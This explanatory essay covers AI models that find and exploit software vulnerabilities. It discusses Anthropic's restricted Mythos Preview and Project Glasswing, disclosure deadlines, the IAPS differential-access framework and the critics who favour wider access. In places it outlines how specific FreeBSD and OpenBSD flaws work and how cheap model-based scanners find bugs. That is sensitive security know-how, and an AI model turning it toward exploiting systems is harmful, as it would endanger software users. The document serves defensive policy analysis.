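# Early access for defenders to AI that finds software vulnerabilities

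## Software flaws, fixes and the idea of a head start

Under early access for defenders, a developer whose AI model is good at finding security flaws gives it first to the people who maintain and protect software, and withholds it from everyone else for a time. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are mistakes in a program that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not permit, such as revealing passwords or running a stranger's commands. Nearly all widely used software has some. For decades, finding them took rare skill, so many stayed in the code for years. In 2026, AI models began to find them by the thousand. Criminals could use the same models as maintainers, so it matters who gets them first. The hope is that defenders will find and repair the flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

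The value of such a head start depends on how flaws get into programs and how fixes reach the machines that need them.

### The life of one flaw

Ghost is open-source software for running blogs and newsletters. Its developer says more than 100,000 websites use it, according to SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites*. OSV's *GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that every version from 3.24.0 to 6.19.0 had the same mistake in how it built database queries. A visitor with no account could use the mistake to read a site's whole database, including the key that gives control over its articles.

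On 15 February 2026, a Claude model made by the AI company Anthropic found the flaw. An Anthropic researcher checked it by hand, tried to write a patch, and emailed Ghost's maintainers the same day. Anthropic's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, includes the email. The maintainers replied within the day and released their own patch on 16 February. A public advisory, which is a short notice of what is wrong and which version fixes it, followed on 18 February. Anthropic held back the full technical details until 3 June.

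The process could hardly have been smoother, but attackers still exploited the flaw. On 7 May, 80 days after the patch, the Chinese research group XLab noticed that someone was stealing keys from Ghost sites that had not updated. The attackers added hidden code to the sites' articles to show visitors a fake "verify you are human" page that tricked them into installing malware. XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* reports 156 hacked domains by 10 May and more than 700 by 17 May. At least two gangs were involved, and on some sites one replaced the other's code within a day. XLab wrote to the owners it could reach, but the vast majority did not answer.

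(One of the malware files has a build date of 16 February, the day of the patch. That proves little about when the attacks began, because the file was something visitors downloaded and played no part in breaking into Ghost.)

An attacker could have used this flaw at any time after the release of version 3.24.0. Until 16 February it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Someone who finds a zero-day can use it against every installation, because owners have no fix to install. The private report on 15 February alerted the maintainers, but every site was still vulnerable, and anyone else who found the flaw could have attacked any of them.

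Once the patch was released, the flaw became an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that has a fix but remains open on systems that have not installed it. Attackers no longer had to discover the flaw themselves, because they could compare the old code with the new and work back from the changed lines to the mistake. At this stage a site stays exposed until it installs the update, and the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on a given system is called the patch gap. Ghost's maintainers wrote the fix in one day, but hundreds of site owners had still not installed it almost three months later. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of the flaws it has reported and cautions there that users may not have widely installed the patches for those counted as "patched upstream". A late update also does not undo a theft, so XLab advised owners to replace every key and password as well.

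A single version of Ghost introduced its flaw, but other flaws have a longer history. In 2003, a programmer wrote a harmless oddity into FFmpeg, a video-processing library that a great many services use. In 2010, somebody reorganized the code around the oddity, which turned it into a vulnerability. It stayed there for 16 years until an Anthropic model found it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, cite it as an example of what earlier tools had missed. The case also shows that old code can acquire new flaws. The vulnerabilities in code already in use, found or not, can be called the stock, and those that new or changed code adds can be called the inflow.

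### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use only by building an exploit, which is working code or input that takes advantage of it. Building the exploit is often harder than finding the vulnerability. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes where they do not belong and crash the program. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily use it to do more.

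Operating systems are designed to make flaws harder to exploit. The Linux kernel places its code and data at random locations in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory still does not know which location to overwrite. A second flaw that leaks memory contents can reveal it. Anthropic's model built nearly a dozen exploits of this type, each chaining two to four vulnerabilities, that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. It also found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely.

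The difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it used to reassure defenders. A defender has to find a flaw to fix it, while an attacker has to find it and then exploit it, so a model that can only find flaws mostly helps defenders. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in early 2026, was like that. Given flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, and got 181 working exploits. The flaws in this test already had patches, so the result measures skill at building exploits, not at finding flaws.

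The same skill makes N-days more dangerous. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. The model may have seen discussions of these bugs in training, but the researchers think it had not, because it wrote equally sophisticated exploits for unpublished flaws.

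Exploits also help defenders judge how urgently a flaw needs repair. In FreeBSD, another operating system, a standard protection at first seemed to block any attack on one flaw. The model then produced a working exploit, which showed that the protection did not cover that piece of code and that the flaw needed urgent repair.

### Ninety days

Publishing a software flaw as soon as it is found warns users but also helps attackers, while telling only the maintainer leaves them free to ignore it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, describes the long-standing convention as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on the maintainer to fix the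 flaw, and the wait after the patch gives users time to install it.

Disclosure deadlines vary. For years, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, told vendors with each report that it would publish the flaw 30 days after a fix, or 90 days after the report if no fix had come (Project Zero, 2019). Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic shortens the period to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and may grant 14 extra days to a maintainer who is close to a fix.

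A disclosure deadline is itself a small head start on a single flaw, useful as long as nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both concluded that this was no longer a safe assumption. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish 90 days after the report in every ordinary case, with the period falling to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set periods of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's stated reason is that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

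Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about what should happen after a patch. Anthropic cut its wait before publishing details from 45 days to 30. Project Zero abolished the wait, so a maker who ships a fix on day 85 now sees the details published on day 90 instead of day 115. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and that a quiet period gives users a false sense of secrecy. The Ghost case partly supports this argument. The attackers plainly did not need Anthropic's write-up, which appeared 27 days after XLab detected them. But the first mass attack that anyone noticed came months after the patch, far from immediately, even allowing for earlier attacks that nobody saw.

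Project Zero is tightening its deadline in steps because vendors objected to a sudden change. Some feared attackers would get details of unfixed flaws. Others said vendors who could not meet a 30-day limit might stop trying.

### How tools look for flaws

Before language models, automated searches for vulnerabilities relied mainly on two kinds of tool. A fuzzer feeds a program many generated inputs, often millions, and watches for crashes. A static analyzer examines the code without running it, for example to check if text typed by a visitor can reach a database query unfiltered. Fuzzers are very good at exposing memory errors, which tend to cause crashes, but they easily miss flaws that only an unusual input triggers. The FFmpeg vulnerability appears only when a single video frame has 65,536 slices, while frames in real video have a handful. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million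 times without meeting that condition. Fuzzers also have difficulty detecting misbehavior that doesn't cause a crash, such as a login page admitting someone it should refuse.

A language model works more like a human researcher. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 reads the code, looks at past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody corrected, and works out what input would break a piece of logic. Carlini and colleagues use a simple set-up for Mythos Preview. They put the program in a container cut off from the internet and ask the model to rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Then they start many copies of the model, each on a different file, with a prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. Each copy runs the program to check suspected bugs and ends with a bug report or nothing. A final copy discards reports that are true but trivial. A thousand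 runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen lesser results. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

### Project Glasswing and the question it raised

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it gave about 50 organizations access through a restricted program called Project Glasswing. Eleven were launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The others build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model on their own systems and on open-source code, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called this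 a departure from how companies had previously released their proprietary frontier models.

The launch statement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the reasoning. Models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and other developers would soon have models that could do the same. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses, and wanted defenders to start work before such models spread. It never meant the restriction to be permanent: the eventual aim was to offer "Mythos-class" models, those with cyber capabilities at least equal to Mythos Preview's, to everyone. (By October Anthropic was moving Glasswing's members into a larger program with several tiers.)

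Outsiders had to take much of this on trust in April. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of the reports for some of them, so anyone can check the full text against the fingerprints when it comes out.

The access window is the period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have, and the lead time is the length of that period. Five factors determine whether an access window leaves software safer than it would be if everyone had received the model at once.

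- Can defenders drain the stock? If the inflow replaces old flaws as fast as people fix them, or if every stronger model exposes another layer, a head start brings relief that soon wears off.
- Do both sides find the same flaws? A repair stops an attacker only if the attacker would have found that flaw. The share of attackers' potential finds that defenders have found too is the overlap, and with a small overlap thousands of fixes could make little difference.
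- Do findings become installed fixes? A report that waits in a maintainer's inbox protects nobody, and the Ghost sites show what can happen even when the maintainer is quick.
- How long does the window last? Defenders need time to search, patch and update, and the window closes when attackers obtain a comparable model, whether they build it, steal it or download it.
- Who gets in? Fifty organizations can cover a great deal of the world's shared software, but a hospital or a volunteer maintainer outside the program has to rely on what those inside choose to repair.

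## The case for giving defenders the tools first

Supporters of a head start expect AI to leave defenders stronger than attackers in the long run. They also think the time before that will be dangerous unless defenders get the tools first. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has argued the long-run claim most confidently. The argument about timing comes mostly from Anthropic and from policy researchers who proposed something like Project Glasswing almost a year before it existed.

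### "The defects are finite"

In April 2026, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, made the long-run argument in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The Firefox team had just searched the browser's code with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release.

Holley writes that attackers used to have the advantage because a browser exposes a great deal of code to hostile websites, and its makers have to defend all of it while an attacker needs only one hole. Browser makers had quietly given up on eliminating exploits and instead tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford one, and even they would hesitate to use it on an ordinary target. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process, so that an attacker who breaks into the page needs another flaw to get out. Mozilla has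 also adopted Rust, a programming language that prevents some very common kinds of flaw, but cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of older C++ code.

Fuzzers helped, though they reach some parts of the code much better than others. The few best human researchers find what fuzzers miss by reasoning through the source code. Holley thinks this gap between what machines and people can find favors the attacker. Defenders can run a machine over the whole program and fix what turns up, but each remaining flaw may take months of skilled work to find. An attacker has to do that work only once, because one flaw is enough, while a defender would have to repeat it for flaw after flaw. If a machine can find whatever a person can, attackers can no longer rely on flaws that defenders' machines miss.

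Two observations from the Firefox work support the argument. The team had found no type or complexity of flaw that people could discover and Mythos Preview could not. The model had also found no flaw that an elite researcher could not have found. This second observation matters because each new model would give attackers a fresh supply of flaws if stronger models kept uncovering ones beyond human understanding. Holley doubts they will, because people build software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about whether each part is correct, which limits how strange its mistakes can be. Holley concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all.

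Holley adds the condition, in a footnote, that code must stay understandable to humans, above all in browsers and operating systems. Otherwise, as AI does more of the programming, codebases may outgrow human comprehension, and their flaws may become more complex at least as fast as the search tools improve.

Any program has a finite number of defects, but that alone settles little, because there may still be too many to fix, or people may add more as they write new code. Holley's main claim is that cheap search can now find nearly all of them. The evidence for that is weaker, because a model that can find every type of flaw may still miss many flaws of each type, and Firefox has a paid security team that most software lacks. The speed of the change does support Holley's claim. Only a few months earlier, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*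 (2026), open-source projects knew AI-written security reports mostly as "unwanted slop", easy to produce and slow to check.

### From sparse to dense search

A simple example shows why finding flaws with less labor could shift the advantage between attackers and defenders. Attackers' supply of zero-days consists of the flaws they have found, minus those that defenders have also found and fixed. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, and each side independently finds 20. On average, the two sides will have fewer than one in common, so after the defenders fix their 20, the attackers keep almost all of theirs. Even if the defenders double their effort, the attackers still lose less than one flaw on average. Such sparse sampling was normal for most of the history of software security, because skilled labor was so scarce that each side examined only a small part of the code.

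Now suppose the sampling is dense, and the defenders find 950 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers who find 20 can expect the defenders to have missed only one of them, even though the attackers are as skilled as before and have worked as hard.

Fuzzers might have helped defenders find the same bugs as attackers, but mostly they did not. Before a fuzzer can test a piece of code, someone has to write a program to connect the two, which takes labor. Even on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, many critical projects have low coverage, and fuzzers work poorly on network protocols. OSS-Fuzz also publishes reports of which code its fuzzers reach, so attackers can search the code they miss. Defenders and attackers then find even fewer of the same bugs than chance would predict.

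A language model needs far less preparation, and defenders can use it on almost any source code. For the first time, they can thoroughly search a large part of the world's software. If developers also ran the model before each release, they could ship new code with few flaws, which would reduce the number of new vulnerabilities while defenders fix existing ones.

The overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find could also rise if both search the same code with the same model, since they will probably find many of the same flaws. That would help defenders even if their search was far from complete. But it is less reliable than finding nearly every flaw, because an attacker can use a different model or deliberately look where defenders have not. Defenders who have found nearly every flaw don't have to guess which ones attackers will find.

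The argument so far concerns zero-days. Releasing a fix for a zero-day in software already in use turns it into an N-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can still exploit on systems without the fix. Fixing many zero-days therefore creates many N-days. Some industrial equipment and household devices rarely receive updates, and some cannot accept them. Attackers used to lack the time to write exploits for most of the serious flaws that became public, but a model that writes exploits removes much of that limit. The argument that defenders will eventually win therefore also implies that they will face a difficult period first.

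### Why Anthropic held the model back

If the flaws in old code can run out, they may run out no matter who gets the model first. That possibility alone is therefore no reason to keep a model from the public. Anthropic's reason for doing so is what attackers could do in the meantime.

Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and attackers did. But fuzzers became an essential tool of defense, and the researchers expect language models to do the same "eventually". They think the advantage will go to whichever side gets the most out of the tools. In the long run that should be defenders, who can direct resources more efficiently and fix bugs before new code ships. In the short run it could be attackers, if AI companies release their models carelessly.

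Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation as one of the primary motives for its limited release. In testing, they worried most about its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble a complete one, even for a user who did not know how. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a working exploit by morning. A general release would therefore have sped up existing attackers and could also have created new ones.

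Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these skills. They came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements made the model better at writing patches. Removing the dangerous skills while keeping the useful ones would be hard. Other companies would probably develop the same skills by making their models better at programming, so Anthropic expected any advantage to be temporary.

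The delay gave defenders time to repair software and Anthropic time to build the safeguards it still lacked. These were filters that would block attackers while letting ordinary customers use the model, and Anthropic planned to test them first on a less dangerous Opus model. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no other company had strong enough safeguards either. The filters might work even if the repairs went slowly, but they would not protect against a rival's model released without them.

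Anthropic was judging its own product, and few outsiders could test it. The best check on its reasoning so far is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them measuring exploitation. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The evidence on discovery was less clear. The companies in Glasswing reported far more flaws than before, but they had also begun spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Anthropic's case for restriction is therefore strongest when it is based on the model's ability to exploit flaws.

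### Differential access

The most complete theory of who should get such models predates Mythos Preview. In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Asymmetry by Design*. The paper introduced "differential access", a strategy of shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

The framework is partly a criticism of how AI companies made decisions at the time. They restricted a capability based on how criminals might misuse it, without asking which defenders could use it well. But an adversary may build its own model, steal one, or wait for an open model to catch up. If a company has meanwhile refused the capability to everyone, defenders face attacks made with a tool they have never had access to. IAPS calls this an "offensive overhang".

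The framework has three approaches, which shade into one another as capabilities become more dangerous.

| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Who gets access | Benefits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk, or already matched by open models | Everyone, with grants, discounts or technical help for chosen defenders | Many people experiment; tools spread to allies | Criminals get the tools too; little oversight |
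| Manage Access | Medium risk, and some higher | Users in tiers, with fewer safeguards for those who pass stricter vetting | Developers can adjust the tiers as risks change | Vetting is slow and costly; poorer defenders may fall behind |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk, such as giving a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A few selected defenders, or at the extreme only the developer and governments | Least misuse | Offensive overhang; less independent research; poorer defenders stay exposed |

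A developer should choose an approach based on what the model can do, what the defenders are like, and what the developer hopes to achieve.

*Asymmetry by Design* uses a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to rate a model's skill from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state). The developer should use the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another counts as a 5. The score is only a proxy for real risk, which also depends on who would attack, at what cost and with what effect. Safeguards can lower the public version's level.

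Defenders differ in how much depends on them (criticality) and in how well they can secure and use the tool (maturity). IAPS would give priority to critical organizations. Some, such as Apple or the large cloud companies, are mature enough to use a powerful model directly. Others, including many power and water operators, lack the staff, so developers may have to help them by way of the security firms and suppliers they already use. Independent researchers and other skilled people outside critical organizations come next. They are numerous and hard to supervise, and would be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities suddenly jumped.

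The developer's goal further narrows the choice of who gets early access. "Reducing security flaws in open-source software" is too broad to guide the choice. A developer that wants to catch mistakes before code is released would choose programmers and the platforms they work on, while one concerned with old code might choose security researchers.

Developers should give defenders an advantage under all three approaches, including the strictest, Deny by Default. The owner of a very dangerous model could withhold it from others but use it on defenders' behalf, by telling software makers about the flaws it finds or by staging a realistic attack on a company that asks for one. For less extreme cases, IAPS suggests that developers agree on a standard early-access period, for example 90 days in which major software makers search their own systems with a new model. It says this could be modeled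 on coordinated disclosure, in which software makers learn of a flaw before the public does, but applied to a whole capability.

Project Glasswing closely resembles the "rapid response force" of central software and security organizations in *Asymmetry by Design*, one of four sample schemes in the paper. That scheme falls under the Manage Access approach. But the framework's examples for Deny by Default include a system that finds and exploits flaws so fast that the existing disclosure process becomes obsolete. Mythos Preview at least came close to that description, yet Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations and, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), opened the program to about 150 more in June. The framework identifies the right things for developers to weigh, but it leaves the hardest borderline cases to their judgment.

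Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped develop the framework, returned to it in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), after Glasswing began. They support managed access as a way to create an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. But they warn that the buffer could fail in the way China's early Covid-19 lockdowns did. The lockdowns kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so many died when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help most urgently, turn models into tools that a hospital or water utility can operate, and send engineers to install them.

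### What has to be true

The case for early access depends on favorable answers to all five questions that Project Glasswing raised and on two further assumptions. Observable evidence could show any of these seven premises to be false.

1. Defenders can exhaust the serious flaws in existing code. This fails if each stronger model, run over unchanged code that an earlier model has already searched, keeps finding serious flaws at about the same rate. It also fails if the inflow outpaces repairs.

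2. Attackers would have found the flaws that defenders fix. A run of zero-day attacks on programs that defenders had already searched thoroughly would count against this. So would an experiment in which two teams searched the same code with different models and came back with mostly different flaws.

3. Fixes reach users in time. Growing backlogs of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be a bad sign, as would more mass attacks like the one on Ghost. Early access could even do net harm if patches led attackers to many flaws that they would never have discovered themselves.

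4. Attackers lack an equally good tool for long enough to matter. They might get in through one of the organizations allowed to use the model, which *Asymmetry by Design* expects to become valuable targets. An open model might catch up before defenders had finished; Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag at about eight months. The premise would also fail if public models could already find and exploit the same flaws.

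5. The chosen defenders look after the software that attackers go for. If attackers simply moved to products that no member maintains, the program would have protected its members and few others. Developers may choose badly without knowing it, because governments hold classified intelligence about threats that companies cannot see, as IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out.

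6. Attackers depend on software flaws. In many break-ins they do not. *Asymmetry by Design* lists five examples of attacks on critical infrastructure, and in three of them the attackers exploited no major vulnerability. In the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, for instance, the main weakness was a remote-access system that did not ask for a second proof of identity. Five chosen examples cannot establish how common this is. But if break-ins continued at the same rate after defenders had removed most of the serious flaws, the premise would be wrong for the victims concerned.

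7. Keeping other people out costs less than it saves. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restriction delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organizations into haves and have-nots. The excluded also include defenders who could have repaired their own software. The most telling evidence against this premise would come after a general release, if repairs by former outsiders leapt and attacks did not.

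## The case for wide access, and the case that finding flaws is not the constraint

Critics of Project Glasswing make two complaints. The first is that attackers already have similar tools, or soon will, so restricting a model mainly keeps it from defenders. If so, Anthropic should have given far more people access. The second is that AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them, so finding more of them early only adds to the backlog. In that case, who would do the repairs mattered more than who got access.

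### "Controlled acceleration"

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, makes the fullest case for wider access in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April. It rejects both unrestricted release and a system that keeps strong models inside a few selected organizations. OpenAI expects cyber-capable AI to spread around the world whatever any one company does, because techniques leak, competitors adapt and open models improve. Mid-tier models can already help criminals with phishing and malware. On this view, a developer can influence only how many defenders are ready when attackers get more capable tools. Those defenders include state agencies, banks and water utilities as well as the big software makers. OpenAI calls this policy "controlled acceleration".

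OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, sorts users into tiers, from people securing a personal project at the bottom to organizations that protect many others at the top. The more permissive the version of the model, the more OpenAI requires of its users, including proof of identity, legal declarations and monitoring. If the risk rises after release, OpenAI can cut quotas, re-verify users' identities or withdraw access. Small hospitals and utilities that could not run such a model themselves would benefit through intermediaries such as security vendors.

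OpenAI still limits its specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to defenders who qualify, so the two companies disagree mainly about how many people to admit and how well anyone can vet them. When it launched the program in February, OpenAI acknowledged that defensive and harmful requests can be hard to tell apart. For example, a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" looks the same whoever owns the code. A developer can get to know fifty organizations, but with thousands of users it has to rely more on automatic checks, so a wider program will probably admit more attackers along with more defenders.

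A narrow program has drawbacks too. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe worries about startups and independent researchers who develop new defenses. Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on security, and David Lie expect the model to do best on code that resembles its training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and worst on unusual software, such as the code in medical devices and industrial controllers (*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security). An attacker who knows medical devices could supply the knowledge the model lacks, but Anthropic's engineers could not. Schneier and Lie argue that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of a whole research community.

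Schneier and Lie challenge the premise that the chosen defenders protect the software that attackers target. But the expert attacker they describe also needs a strong model, and a general release would provide one. Their argument therefore supports their proposal to admit vetted specialists from neglected fields, but not a general release.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access with conditions, find Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans incomplete because neither company has a concrete strategy for turning access to a model into protection for a hospital. Security vendors have little reason to build products for hospitals, which are a small and varied group of customers, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to move from managing access to promoting it. Their example is UPGRADE, a US health research program that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital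 systems. One of its teams is building a digital replica of a hospital to test the tools on.

### What small models could find

The case for wide access would be much stronger if public models could already do what Mythos Preview does. Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security startup AISLE, tested this within two days of Anthropic's announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight other models, most of them small or cheap, the faulty code for two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

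One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server that lets a stranger on the network take full control of the machine. The faulty function copies a credential of up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with fewer than 100 bytes left, so the excess overwrites neighboring memory. Fort gave the models only this function, with a note on what it did and where the data came from. All eight found the overflow, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text, often words).

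The other was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is subtler. The code does not check the lower end of a range of numbers sent by another computer. It also compares such numbers in a way that goes wrong when they are about two billion apart, so one carefully chosen number can pass two tests that no number should be able to pass together. The program then tries to use memory that does not exist, and crashes. One of the eight models identified the whole sequence, another identified part of it, and a third described the code as secure. Fort had hinted in the prompt that the models should consider what happens when the numbers wrap around.

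Fort concludes that the advantage comes from the system built around a model, the software that chooses which code to examine, checks results and filters out mistakes. He writes that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

But recognizing a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase, partly because whoever selected the function has already done most of the search. Searching a whole codebase also produces many more false alarms. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten, and wrongly flags only 1% of the sound functions, produces about 1,000 false alarms, and someone has to check all the flagged functions to find the ten.

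Most of the small models did far worse than 1% on the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. After a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in it, Fort ran six models on that code three times each. Only one called it safe every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. Fort added this result to the article and describes the original scores as an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search.

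Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested models on the same two flaws but gave them less help. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were given the whole file and made eight attempts at each flaw. None of the 40 attempts on OpenBSD gave a fully correct account, and only one named the right function as the main problem. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 named the right function and explained part of the flaw in two of its eight attempts, while the other models never put that function first. When Semgrep supplied only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did the same in all eight attempts.

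Mythos Preview also starts from a single file, so the whole-file test is a reasonable comparison. But Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, and a model that fails in all eight attempts might still succeed at least once in that many runs.

Fort responded in *System Over Model* with a scanner, a short program that passes every file to a cheap model in three stages. The model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it, then uses the briefing to look for flaws, and finally tries repeatedly to disprove each flaw it finds. Across six models, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the 1,653-line file that contained it. It raised a false alarm about that flaw in one of 18 runs on the patched file, so filtering can remove much of the weakness that Brower exposed.

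Fort then ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using the smallest model OpenAI offered. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after filtering. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one bug, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a 26-year-old memory error. Model use for the whole project cost under $100, not counting the time people spent on review.

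This is good evidence that cheap models can find real, previously unreported flaws, but much weaker evidence that they can find what Mythos Preview finds. Fort tuned the prompts for memory errors, which include the FreeBSD flaw, and expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found. He does not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) warn more generally in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* against treating the rediscovery of a known flaw as proof of discovery. Engineers who know what they are looking for can build some of the answer into the tool.

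Other groups have had success with public models. Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to reproduce, or make progress toward, findings in five projects. AISLE and Anthropic each earned credit for three FreeBSD security advisories in the same release cycle. Mythos Preview does not lead on every type of flaw. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, it came 15th of 17 at finding known cases of a web flaw that lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. Semgrep cautions that it graded Mythos differently from the rest and that Mythos was looking for many other types of flaw at the same time.

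Several of these companies sell competing tools, so they have reasons to play down one restricted model. Still, their results cast doubt on the premise that attackers lack an equally good tool, at least for finding flaws. Fort has published his scanner, and a capable criminal group could build one much like it.

### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic also has an interest in how people see its model, and in April it released too little information for outsiders to judge. Schneier and Lie called the announcement a "highlight reel". Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but that figure does not show how many false alarms the model raised before anyone filtered its output. If a model raises thousands, skilled people still have to sort through them.

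A flaw's age is not enough to show that finding it matters. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a 20-year-old mistake may sit in code no attacker can reach, and that private researchers may have known about an old flaw for years without telling anyone. They add that a closed program makes the model's findings harder to assess, because few people can measure how often the model is wrong or how much work it creates for maintainers. A broader program like OpenAI's, which was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, offers more chances for independent measurement.

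Schneier's view of Mythos became harsher over time. In late April, he and Barath Raghavan called it "a real but incremental step" in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security. They expected defenders to win eventually, after perhaps a few years of constant hacks on equipment that is hard to patch. By June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on the same blog, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it strange that almost none of the reported flaws had patches, and suspected "something fishy about the data".

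The complaint about missing data is fair, but it also undermines Schneier's denial, because outsiders do not have enough information to show whether Anthropic's model is better. Anthropic has since opened a public record of its reports, which lets outsiders examine the severity ratings Claude assigned, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. The record only partly answers the complaint, because it leaves out the false alarms that Anthropic discarded before reporting.

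### A clear gain in exploits, an unclear one in discovery

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploitation, and that it was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on newer and harder tests. Skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, the scores matched because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing's members received, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

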